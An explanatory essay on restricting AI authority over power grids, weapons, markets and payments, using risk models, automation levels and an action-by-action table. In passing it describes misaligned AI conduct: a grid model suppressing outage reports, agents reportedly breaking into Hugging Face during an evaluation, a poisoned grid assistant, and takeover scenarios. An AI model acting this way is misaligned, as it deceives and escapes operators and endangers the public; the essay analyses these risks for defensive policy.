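# Limiting AI authority over weapons, critical infrastructure and finance

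## What it means to limit an AI system's authority

Limiting an AI system's authority means restricting what it is permitted and technically able to do without a person's approval. These limits matter most for critical systems, meaning those whose misuse or failure could cause mass harm, such as nuclear command, a power grid or a securities market. The AI can still analyse, forecast and recommend, but people keep certain decisions, however good the AI becomes at making them.

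A power grid operator decides which transmission lines to connect and disconnect as demand shifts and equipment fails. A grid company might buy an AI model that predicts overloads and works out a switching sequence to relieve them. The company could have the model display the sequence to the operator, who decides whether to carry it out, or it could connect the model to the control software and let it switch the lines itself. The model has the same training, skill and blind spots in both arrangements, but when it controls the lines, a mistake can cut off a city instead of only putting a bad recommendation on a screen.

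### Capability, access and authority

Capability is what a system could accomplish if it had the means. Access is the means it actually has: network connections, passwords, tools and accounts. Authority is the part of that access the system may use without asking anyone. A simple script wired to a circuit breaker has authority over the breaker, while a far more capable model that can only print text to a screen has none. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly treats what a system can do and which actions people permit it to take as separate causes of its effects.

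An AI system can also have access that it isn't permitted to use. For example, a company may forbid its advisory model to switch lines while the account the model runs under still has switching rights. The prohibition then holds only if the model complies and nobody steals the account. Anyone judging whether a limit is real has to check the account's access rights as well as the policy.

Why set the limit on authority and not on capability? One reason is that authority is easier to inspect. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem of controlling AI as a gap,

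G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can compute it. They add that a widening gap does not prove control inadequate, because existing safeguards may still have margin to spare. An auditor who wants to know a system's authority faces a more tractable job. The auditor can list the breakers the system can open, the largest order it can place and the accounts it can draw on, and can do so without settling how intelligent it is.

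Such a list captures formal authority, which is the recognised right to decide, better than it captures effective authority, which is actual influence over the decision. If the grid operator has approved the model's last five hundred sequences unchanged, and has about forty seconds to consider each, the model has most of the effective authority even though the operator holds all the formal authority.

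That need not be alarming, since people rely every day on instruments they cannot check. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not establish that society has lost human control, because people may keep "effective decision rights", the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In the control room, human control depends on whether the operator has enough information to disagree with the model, and whether the company could still run the grid with the model switched off.

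### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role by its position relative to the loop, the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene. If the operator leaves the room, a system with a human in the loop waits, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead.

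Weapons policy uses these terms most formally. The main US document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) matches the directive's categories to the loop terms. A human is "out of the loop" if the weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further human action. A human is "on the loop" if they can monitor an engagement and halt it. "In the loop" corresponds to what the directive calls semi-autonomous weapons.

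The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" weapons, such as certain guided missiles, which strike a target that a person has identified, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). The person chooses the target but may have no part in what happens after launch. The phrase "human in the loop" is therefore uninformative unless it is clear what the person approves. A grid operator might approve one switching action, a plan of forty actions, or a standing rule under which the model switches lines for a month. The company could describe any of these as human approval.

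Official wording can be loose in the same way. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) cautions that this does not mean such weapons operate with a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment in deciding where and when to deploy a weapon, well before the weapon has found a target.

### Three pathways to catastrophe

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order. Existential risks, which threaten humanity's long-term potential, are a subset. A pathway is a way such harm could happen, and limits on an AI system's authority are relevant to three pathways.

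Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. A grid model trained to minimise reported outages might learn to suppress the reports, letting a fault spread unnoticed across a region. Malfunction means that the system fails at its intended job, as when the model misreads a broken sensor during a heatwave and disconnects the lines carrying the load. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, which can happen even when the software works as its designers intended. For example, an intruder might take over the model's account and order a blackout.

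Other writers classify the risks differently. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, draw on earlier governance research that distinguished misuse and accidents from structural risks, which arise from the way a technology reshapes its surroundings. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, list four sources of risk: malicious use, organisational accidents, "rogue" AIs that escape control, and an AI race in which competitors deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them. The race is hard to class as a pathway to harm because competition acts indirectly. It gives a company a reason to connect a model to a city's circuit breakers, and a blackout then comes through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. In judging a limit on an AI system's authority, it is better to treat competition as pressure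 to loosen the limit.

In all the grid examples, harm depends on the model being able to change the state of the grid, or of its reporting, without a person's approval. This shared step explains why the safeguard attracts people who otherwise worry about different things. Removing that ability might interrupt each pathway, but the operator could still approve a plan that relies on the broken sensor, or the intruder could steal the operator's password instead of the model's. Sienicki and Sienicki say that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk along that pathway, but that one has to examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before claiming anything about overall risk.

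### Risk factors and security factors

In the study of existential risk, a measure that lowers several risks at once is called a security factor. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed two ways of dividing up the total danger to humanity. The familiar way is by source, such as asteroids, pandemics or unaligned AI. The other is by how much lower the total would be without a given condition of the world, such as war between great powers. A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of existential catastrophe without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, restating the idea, include conditions that weaken humanity's ability to respond. A security factor is a condition that lowers that probability.

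In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord estimated the total existential risk over the coming century at one in six. He guessed that a guarantee against great-power war, his main example, would remove about a tenth of that risk. The reduction, about one in sixty, is far larger than the risk he attributes to asteroids.

The idea can be written as a difference between two conditional probabilities. Let C be a catastrophe within some stated period and F the factor:

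Δ = P(C | F) − P(C | not F).

F is a risk factor if Δ is positive and a security factor if Δ is negative. Ord's figure for war is a slightly different quantity, because he compares a world without war to the present one, in which war may or may not come. If q is the probability of war, the reduction he describes equals q × Δ. If q were one in three, for example, a reduction of one in sixty would imply that war raises the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points, from 15% to 20%.

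For a limit on AI authority, L, the benefit is

B = P(C | no L) − P(C | L),

with C now standing for catastrophe in the broader sense, including disasters from which humanity would recover. The limit is a security factor if B is greater than zero and the reduction comes through several pathways. Simple models can put numbers on the two terms, but the comparison is easy to get wrong even before anyone does so.

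A correlation between limits on AI and fewer accidents can be mistaken for an effect of the limits. Utilities that keep operators in charge may also be better funded and less hurried than those that do not, and a lower accident rate among them could result from the better funding. The two probabilities therefore have to describe the same utility with and without the limit. Ord does this in his own example by imagining a button that removes war and leaves everything else as it was. He has since drawn a similar distinction for climate change, between actions that lowered the risk, such as cutting emissions, and evidence that the risk was lower all along, such as finding that temperatures respond less to emissions than scientists had feared.

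Factors also overlap. Ord points out that removing one achieves less if another has already been removed, so their contributions need not sum to the total. An approval step adds less protection against misuse to a grid that already keeps intruders out than to a badly defended one, though it may add just as much protection against a faulty model.

The numbers deserve little trust. *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four people wrote for a red-teaming exercise, welcomes the concept of risk and security factors but doubts the estimates. Existential catastrophes have no track record from which to take a base rate, and the critique finds no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. Its writers could not agree whether unreliable numbers are better than none. This suggests that, for limits on AI authority, the formula is mainly useful for making clear what is being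 compared, and that the evidence will more often show whether a limit raises or lowers risk than by how much.

Ord had a different worry about his idea, which he called "a dangerous observation". Almost anything good for society, including better education, could count as a security factor, and people might use the label to justify general good works while neglecting specific dangers. "Keep humans in charge of AI" is much more open to that objection than a rule that names the breakers, the actions that need approval and the person who approves them.

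### The claim and two doubts

Companies and governments now face this choice. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software to pursue a goal. As of late 2026, agents can plan and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. They still make mistakes, but a firm can often let one operate equipment or move money by giving it little more than an account with the right permissions. In defence, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes the careful integration of AI into command and control as "increasingly essential for military strength". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, although such weapons are not yet in widespread development.

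The case for limiting an AI system's authority depends on reserved decisions, which the system may prepare but only a person may make. The claim is that reserving the right decisions in critical systems reduces the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, malfunction and misuse alike, and continues to do so as AI systems become more capable. The claim about more capable systems is the most ambitious part, and there are two reasons to doubt it.

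Competition creates pressure against requiring human approval, because approval takes time and a military or trading firm that waits for it may lose to one that does not. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside argue that such pressure can lead rivals to hand over control even though the result is in nobody's interest, and they warn of automated warfare in which accidents escalate before people can intervene. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates how hard this pressure is to resist. It recommends bringing AI into command and control, even though it lists keeping meaningful human control there as a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. A limit that only the more cautious side observes may also shift power to the less cautious side.

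The other doubt is that the person may remain in the process without affecting the outcome. In a 2012 report on robotic weapons, Human Rights Watch counted some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Nominal oversight is human approval that is formally in place but does not catch errors. It can result from too little time, too many requests, or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. If an operator approves everything, P(C | L) is about equal to P(C | no L), and the benefit B falls to roughly zero. B could become negative if the company relies on the operator to catch mistakes and spends less on its other defences.

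## Working out which catastrophes the limit can prevent

Even an approval step that works perfectly can prevent only catastrophes that depend on the actions it covers. For example, requiring approval before a grid company's AI model can open circuit breakers would not stop a terrorist from using an AI model to help design a pathogen. An estimate of a limit's benefit must therefore account for how many catastrophes depend on authority that someone gave to an AI, as well as how often the approval step works.

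### A simple model

Each pathway i gets three numbers:

- p_i is the probability of a catastrophe through that pathway, within some stated period and with no limit in place.
- s_i is the share of those catastrophes that need authority someone granted to an AI.
- q_i is the fraction of that share that the limit stops. (It has nothing to do with the q that stood for the probability of war earlier.)

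The proportional reduction in risk is

R = Σ(p_i · s_i · q_i) / Σ p_i.

The numerator is the benefit B from the previous section, split by pathway. Adding the pathways is reasonable if catastrophes are rare and each one counts only once, so an analyst has to classify an intruder's exploitation of a faulty model as either misuse or malfunction, not both. The formula also holds only if the limit causes no catastrophes of its own. Where waiting for approval could be disastrous, the analyst has to subtract the harm from the delay.

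The "someone" in the definition of s must be a person or organisation that the limit binds. An attacker who runs an AI agent on his own computers has given it plenty of authority, but a rule for grid companies cannot take that authority away, so his attack falls outside s.

Here is an example. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Pathway | p (per thousand) | s | q | Prevented (per thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
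| Misalignment | 4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Malfunction | 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.12 |
| Misuse | 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Total | 10 | | | 2.12 |

The limit reduces the risk by about 21%, from 10 per thousand to 7.88. If q is 0.1 for every pathway, the limit reduces the risk by only 0.36 per thousand, or under 4%.

The two cases could have the same reserved decisions and the same people signing off on them, but in one the approvers stop at least half of what reaches them, and in the other they stop a tenth. A regulator who sees only the list of reserved decisions cannot tell which case applies. Better checking could raise the benefit almost sixfold without reserving any more decisions.

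Even with perfect checking (q = 1 throughout), the limit would reduce the risk by 36%, and the other 64% would need different safeguards. Malfunction is the least likely pathway in the example, but it supplies more than half of the benefit because so much of its risk depends on granted authority. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that an aggregate score can mask weak protection in one channel when others improve. The 21% average does so here, since the limit removes 56% of the malfunction risk but only 10% of the misuse risk.

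### Malfunction

Malfunction probably has the highest s. If a grid company never connects its model to the breakers, a misread sensor cannot lead the model to open them, and a model that is merely faulty will not try to gain access another way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* separates harm caused by a model succeeding at something people do not want from harm caused by its failing at something they do want. A limit on authority is well suited to preventing harm from failures, since an incompetent system does damage mainly where people have deployed it.

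The same paper recounts the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which a large sell order in stock-index futures, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, set off a fall that erased almost $1 trillion of US market value. Prices rebounded within half an hour. The algorithms could contribute to the fall only because firms had let them trade without human approval. Each algorithm may have done what its owner wanted, so the crash is not a clear case of malfunction, and the paper uses it as a precedent for gradual loss of control. Firms had spent years handing trading over to machines before the collapse, which took minutes.

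The value of s should be below 1 because some malfunctions do harm through advice alone. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that well-intentioned users can act on unreliable output from a system that has little autonomy. If an operator shuts down a line because of a bad forecast, the model had no authority over the line, so the accident belongs in the part of the risk that s leaves out. But if the model used to switch the line itself, and the new approval step merely puts the same error in front of an operator who accepts it, the accident was within reach of the limit and lowers q.

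### Misuse

People can often misuse an AI that has no authority to act. In the pathogen scenario in *Dimensional Characterization*, a developer releases a biological design tool, and a malicious person uses it to help design, produce and release a biological agent. The AI makes some of these steps easier, but the person carries them out. The countermeasures are to reduce the tool's capabilities beforehand or to limit the pandemic afterwards, and neither changes what the AI is authorized to do.

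Cyberattacks are similar. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems and reportedly damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Modern AI probably had no part in it. An attacker with an AI agent could attempt something comparable against a plant that uses no AI.

Authority does matter when the misuser needs a system that someone else has already given authority, as when they take over a grid model's account or give orders to a fleet of autonomous weapons. The limit then helps only if the person approving the action is not the misuser. A commander who wants an unlawful strike will approve it, which is one reason to give misuse a modest q as well as a low s.

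The conceptual failure-mode analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki reflects this difference between pathways. It traces how harm could start, spread and get past each barrier, without estimating probabilities. Sienicki and Sienicki list seven factors for misalignment: capability, autonomy, external access, persistence, strategic competence, the degree of misalignment and the weakness of safeguards. For misuse, they keep capability, access and weak safeguards, and add the severity of the human misuse. They omit autonomy because a system can amplify what a user does without acting much on its own. They caution that a factor left out of a shortened expression may still be relevant.

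External access appears in both lists, which is a further reason to remove a model's switching rights rather than only forbid their use. Without those rights, the model's account is much less useful to an intruder, and a misaligned or faulty model cannot use it to switch lines. A limit enforced through access rights should therefore protect against more pathways than one that relies on the model to request approval.

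### Misalignment

A misaligned system might cause a catastrophe with authority it already holds, and the limit directly addresses this case. It might instead take access that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Or it might persuade people to act for it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even a text-only interface gives a system indirect influence if people rely on its recommendations.

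How much each route matters depends on how capable the system is. A weak misaligned system can do little beyond what its permissions allow, so s should be fairly high. A system that can break into networks and plan around opposition can also act beyond its permissions, so s is lower. *Dimensional Characterization* describes an extreme case, a sudden loss of control based on a fictional scenario in which a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones. The paper's countermeasures apply mainly before deployment, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. A rule about who may switch power lines would do very little to prevent that kind of catastrophe.

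However, the paper's own historical parallel suggests that s may not fall to zero. The paper compares a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the military overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende. The state had already given the Chilean military weapons and a chain of command. An AI system that already ran weapons or communications would be in a similar position. A system that first had to acquire control of them would need more time and steps, which would give people more chances to notice.

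This matters for the claim that the limit keeps working as AI improves. Suppose that, in the invented example, s for misalignment falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The total reduction then falls from 21% to 17%. If misalignment also becomes four times as likely, the reduction falls to about 11%. The limit would then prevent slightly more catastrophes than in the original example, 2.32 per thousand against 2.12, but a much smaller share of the total.

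Gradual loss of control is hard to fit into the three pathways. *Dimensional Characterization* describes a version in which AI displaces human labour across the economy until people can no longer afford basic needs and lose their autonomy. To the extent that this happens through delegation, s is close to 1, since people hand over the authority themselves. But q may be tiny, because no single decision looks dangerous enough to reserve for humans.

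### Which catastrophes remain

The model counts every catastrophe equally, although some would be far harder to recover from than others. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that if a safeguard mostly prevents the recoverable catastrophes, it can reduce total existential risk even though the remaining ones are harder to recover from on average.

A limit on AI authority might well have this effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of misalignment catastrophes would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, along with 10% of misuse catastrophes and 1% of malfunctions. The limit would then prevent 21% of all catastrophes but only 14% of the existential ones, because it works best against malfunctions, which are the least likely to be existential. The 21% figure is relevant to someone mainly concerned with blackouts and market crashes, but it is too high for someone concerned with human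 extinction.

### What experts say about the probabilities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to estimate p. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

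The researchers asked experts to rate 24 types of AI risk over the five years to 2030. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. They rated a risk by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy.

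The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and organisations carried on as usual. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4), 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5) and about 17% for misalignment. With "pragmatic mitigations", the average estimates for these three risks fell to about 12%, 12% and 9%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or above, including lack of capability or robustness, the category closest to malfunction.

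Putting these figures straight into the model would be a mistake. The categories overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment and failure, and an AI that helped make a bioweapon could count under both that category and weapons. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask for the probability that at least one catastrophe would occur, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

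The absolute numbers are also unreliable. The experts were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a track record, and the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They cite tournaments in which forecasters put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million, so the survey and tournament figures do not contradict each other outright, but the gap between them is still very large.

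The proportional reduction, R, depends only on the ratios between the pathways' values of p, so multiplying every p by ten leaves R unchanged. The Delphi estimates for misalignment and for weapons and cyberattacks are of similar size, so it is at least not absurd to give misalignment and misuse the same p.

These results do not help estimate s or q. Saeri and colleagues did not ask which mitigations work, and they deliberately left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so different experts may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks is therefore not an estimate of the effect of limiting AI authority. The results may be more useful for deciding which sectors to examine, since the experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors for most risks.

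### Choosing a safeguard without knowing the probabilities

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give a deeper reason to distrust any value of p. They argue in *Dark Speculation* that nobody can even list the catastrophes from advanced AI that need probabilities. They contrast this with drug safety, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug damages the liver, but everyone knows what liver damage is and how to test for it. With AI, nobody has yet thought of some of the relevant events, and analysts tend to infer future dangers from past ones.

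This uncertainty is the best argument for a safeguard that covers several pathways. Compare the limit in the example with a specialised safeguard, say a training method that prevents half of all misalignment catastrophes and does nothing else. With p at 4, 2 and 4 per thousand, the training method reduces total risk by 20%, almost the same as the limit's 21%. Now suppose that the estimate for misalignment was wrong, and the other two were right:

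| True p for misalignment (per thousand) | Training method | Limit on authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 21% |
| 16 | 36% | 18% |

The training method is much better than the limit if misalignment is the main danger, and close to useless if it is not. The limit gives a similar result either way. Whatever the three probabilities are, the limit's reduction is between 10% and 56%, the lowest and highest values of s · q in the example. A government that does not know which danger is greatest has good reason to want the 10% minimum that the limit provides, but this is not a reason to go without the training method.

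A limit can also protect against dangers that nobody has thought of. If a model cannot open a breaker, it cannot do so for any reason, foreseen or not. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that enforced permissions can block some harmful actions without anyone first identifying each dangerous behaviour.

But s and q are uncertain too. A government that doesn't know what the unimagined catastrophes are can't know what share of them would pass through a breaker. To make some progress, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that another, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. They base this on an exercise in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, with the street corner and wind direction specified. Someone setting limits on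 AI could adapt the method by marking, in each scenario, any step that requires an AI to use authority it was given. The proportion of scenarios with such a step, weighted by likelihood, would be a rough estimate of s, though only for the catastrophes that the writers had managed to imagine.

### A common point of failure

The limit is attractive because it protects against several kinds of failure, but this also means that those protections can all be lost at once. Suppose three separate safeguards protect against misalignment, malfunction and misuse, and each has a one in ten chance of being out of action. If they fail independently, all three are down together one time in a thousand. If a single approval desk with the same chance of failure does all three jobs, all three protections are lost one time in ten. The expected reduction in risk may be the same, but a society that relies on the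 desk is far more likely to have no protection at all.

Adding more approvers does not necessarily solve this. If two operators look at the same broken sensor, the second approval adds almost nothing. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that the number of checks provides little assurance by itself, because checks that share a model, a data source, infrastructure or a mistaken assumption may fail together. They recommend stronger authorisation, with fewer shared failure modes, as the potential consequences grow, while allowing for the harm that delay can cause. In a control room, this could mean an independent sensor to catch malfunctions, a second person with separate credentials to catch misuse, and a hardware limit that software cannot override in case the model is misaligned.

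A shared check can be weaker than it looks if catastrophes tend to begin when it works worst. An approval desk might stop 60% of dangerous actions on ordinary days but only 10% during a crisis, when requests pile up and everyone is in a hurry. If crises take up 5% of the year, the desk's average over all days is about 58%. But if half of all catastrophes would begin in a crisis, the model should use q = 35%.

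## Deciding which decisions to reserve for people

An organisation can choose which decisions to reserve for people by listing every action its AI system could trigger, rating each one, assigning it a level of authority, and recording who may change that level. It has to assess each action separately because the same system may do some jobs where mistakes are harmless and others where a mistake could black out a city.

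### Listing the actions

The list of reserved decisions should include actions that the system can trigger through other software. A grid company's model might have no permission to operate circuit breakers but write a demand forecast that scheduling software reads every five minutes. If nobody checks the forecast, the model can in effect raise or lower the output of power stations. Whoever draws up the list has to trace each of the system's outputs until it reaches either a person who could stop it or a physical or financial effect.

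Some actions are easy to miss because they do no harm by themselves. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) proposes boundaries around irreversible decisions, critical resources such as energy controls and privileged credentials, and "self-expansion", in which a system increases its own permissions, connections or capabilities without outside approval. Creating a user account belongs on the list of decisions reserved for people because it can be a form of self-expansion.

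### Rating each action

**Irreversibility** is how hard it would be to undo the harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, scores it from 0 to 1. Reading data scores 0, editing a file with a version history 0.10, sending an email 0.80, a committed financial transaction 0.90 and permanent deletion 1. These scores are defaults, not measurements, and the proposal lets a company override them where backups or approval workflows change how reversible an action is.

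Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that reversibility is a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. Backups make an action easier to undo, but approval does not. Without that distinction, a company could rate payments as reversible because a manager approves them, then stop requiring the manager's approval because payments are rated reversible.

Ratings should also cover the harm, not just the equipment. An operator can restore a city's power within hours, but this will not bring back a patient who died when their ventilator lost power.

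**Spread** is how far the harm could reach, from one account to a whole region. Minor actions can add up, so it may be necessary to limit their total. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a framework for military AI agents, proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action a has a score ι(a) between 0 and 1, and the agent must stop and ask for renewed authorisation when

Σ ι(a) ≥ I_B,

where the sum runs over everything it has done so far and I_B is a cap set by the commander. With a cap of 2, an agent could take ten actions scored 0.2 before stopping. But its first action could also be to transmit a weapons release authorisation, which scores 1 and leaves the total below the cap. A budget of this kind can supplement a list of reserved decisions but cannot replace it.

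**Time available** matters in relation to the time a person needs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a framework for AI in software security, divides the time available by the time needed. If an operator has forty seconds to consider a switching sequence and a proper check takes two minutes, the ratio is one third. Ghanem argues that when the ratio is below 1, the choice is between letting the system act within preset bounds and not automating the action.

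A **safe state** is a condition in which a system does no harm if left alone. An invoice can usually go unpaid for a day while someone looks into it, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. If a system has a safe state, it can enter that state whenever nobody answers a request for approval.

**Whether errors show in time** depends on having some check that is independent of the AI. A second AI model may share the first one's blind spots, and Ghanem proposes measuring this with the ratio

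ρ = (share of the AI's own errors that the check misses) / (share of independently planted errors that it misses).

If the second model misses 10% of planted errors but 30% of the first model's errors, ρ is 3, and a test that used only planted errors would understate the miss rate threefold. Fixed software, such as a program that calculates whether a power line will overload, is less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but it catches only the faults it was written to catch. Ghanem treats exposure to attackers as a separate criterion, but it also affects whether checks catch errors, because an attacker who can shape the AI's inputs will try to keep the error hidden.

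### Ten levels and four stages

The best-known scale for describing authority comes from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used ten levels, based on an earlier scale by Sheridan and Verplank:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
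| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if the computer decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring people |

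Up to level 4, a person carries out the action. Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. From level 7 up, people usually learn about the action too late to stop it.

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. An AI model for a power grid might collect sensor readings and predict overloads without human involvement, then suggest one switching sequence, but be unable to switch anything itself.

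The scale is useful for recording what a system is permitted to do, but it is a poor guide to how people will behave when working with that system. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with their colleague David Kaber that such models may not describe operators in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often differ from what happens in practice. Sheridan himself, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, doubts that dividing work between people and machines can be made into a science.

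### When the AI controls the analysis

A system that can only recommend actions may still largely determine what happens. Suppose a power grid model evaluates two hundred switching sequences and shows the operator three. The operator makes the final choice, but if all three rest on the same bad sensor reading, the operator has no good option and may have no way to tell.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while also monitoring instruments and attacking targets. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot kept control over weapon release. The pilots made significantly more tracking errors when they did all the targeting by hand than when the computer did some or all of it, evidently because the computer's help freed attention for flying.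 But a pilot who has not searched for the target has less basis for doubting that it is the right one.

The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), sorts software into five categories by how much control it has over hazards, with category 1 the most autonomous. Category 2 covers software that controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. It also covers software that only displays information, if the operator must act on it immediately to prevent an accident. Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) write in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* that software with more control requires more effort to show that it is reliable. Such a display can therefore need nearly as much testing as a fully autonomous controller.

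The most relevant recent review is *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, examined 226 sources on advanced AI in critical infrastructure. They describe a hypothetical grid assistant that only retrieves documents and gives advice. An attacker corrupts one of its sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who is short of time and tired of alarms accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Other software then reuses the bad information, which delays the recovery.

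Thapa and colleagues call this a degradation of control authority, in which the operator keeps the right to decide but in practice loses control over the outcome. They trace it to automation bias, systems that pursue a badly specified objective, systems that behaved well in training but pursue a different goal in use, and machines that act faster than people can check. The evidence that these things can happen is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how often they do. Only 40 of the sources dealt with control authority, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence, and the researchers describe their work as a qualitative synthesis that involved judgement in sorting the sources.

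### Assigning a level

For high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions, Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" as the default, which means limiting an AI system's authority, its connections to other systems, and the damage it can do. Measures include narrow permissions, isolation from other networks, a way to reverse changes, and human approval at set points. Limiting connections matters for the grid model that writes forecasts, because removing its switching rights would not stop the scheduling software from reading those forecasts. They also list the design of such deployments as an open research problem, so the recommendation is a sensible direction but not a proven method.

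Under Ghanem's more explicit rule, an AI may act unsupervised only if the action is quick to undo, has minor consequences, can be independently checked and is hard for attackers to influence. If there is no time for review, the AI may act within preset limits, provided the action is reversible or can be independently checked. If there is time, a person should first approve any action that is irreversible or has severe consequences. The AI should only advise if there is no good independent check and either the consequences are severe or attackers can shape the inputs. Ghanem leaves each organisation to define "high" and "low" for each criterion, so two companies could follow the same rule and reserve different decisions for people.

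### Six functions compared

The levels in this table are judgements based on the ratings. They do not come from a regulation or standard.

| Function | Can people undo it? | Possible spread | Time to decide | Safe state | Do errors show in time? | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear release | No | Worldwide | Minutes, if under attack | Not launching | No | 1 |
| Missile-warning assessment | Only until someone acts on it | Worldwide | Minutes | None | Sometimes, if separate sensors disagree | 3 |
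| Line protection | Usually | One line, sometimes a region | Fraction of a second | Line disconnected | Tests can find many in advance | 7 for a fixed relay; 4 for AI advice on settings |
| Generator dispatch | Usually, within minutes | A region | Minutes | Previous schedule, for a short time | Usually | 6 within limits; 5 outside them |
| Share orders | Only by trading again at a new price | One firm, sometimes the market | Milliseconds to hours | No new orders | Often too late for large orders | 7 within caps; 5 above them |
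| Supplier payments | Only if the recipient or bank cooperates | Usually one firm | Days | Payment held | Often only after payment | 5 |

Nuclear release gets the strictest limits on AI because nobody could undo a mistaken launch. Leaders may have only minutes to respond, but that does not justify letting an AI decide. Ghanem's principle is that a machine should not be able to take any action that is outside its preset bounds and cannot wait for approval. People disagree about whether an AI may recommend a response. Leaders with ten minutes might want help comparing their options, but they would have little chance of finding a flaw in the recommendation. An AI could still help with planning in peacetime, when people have months to check its work.

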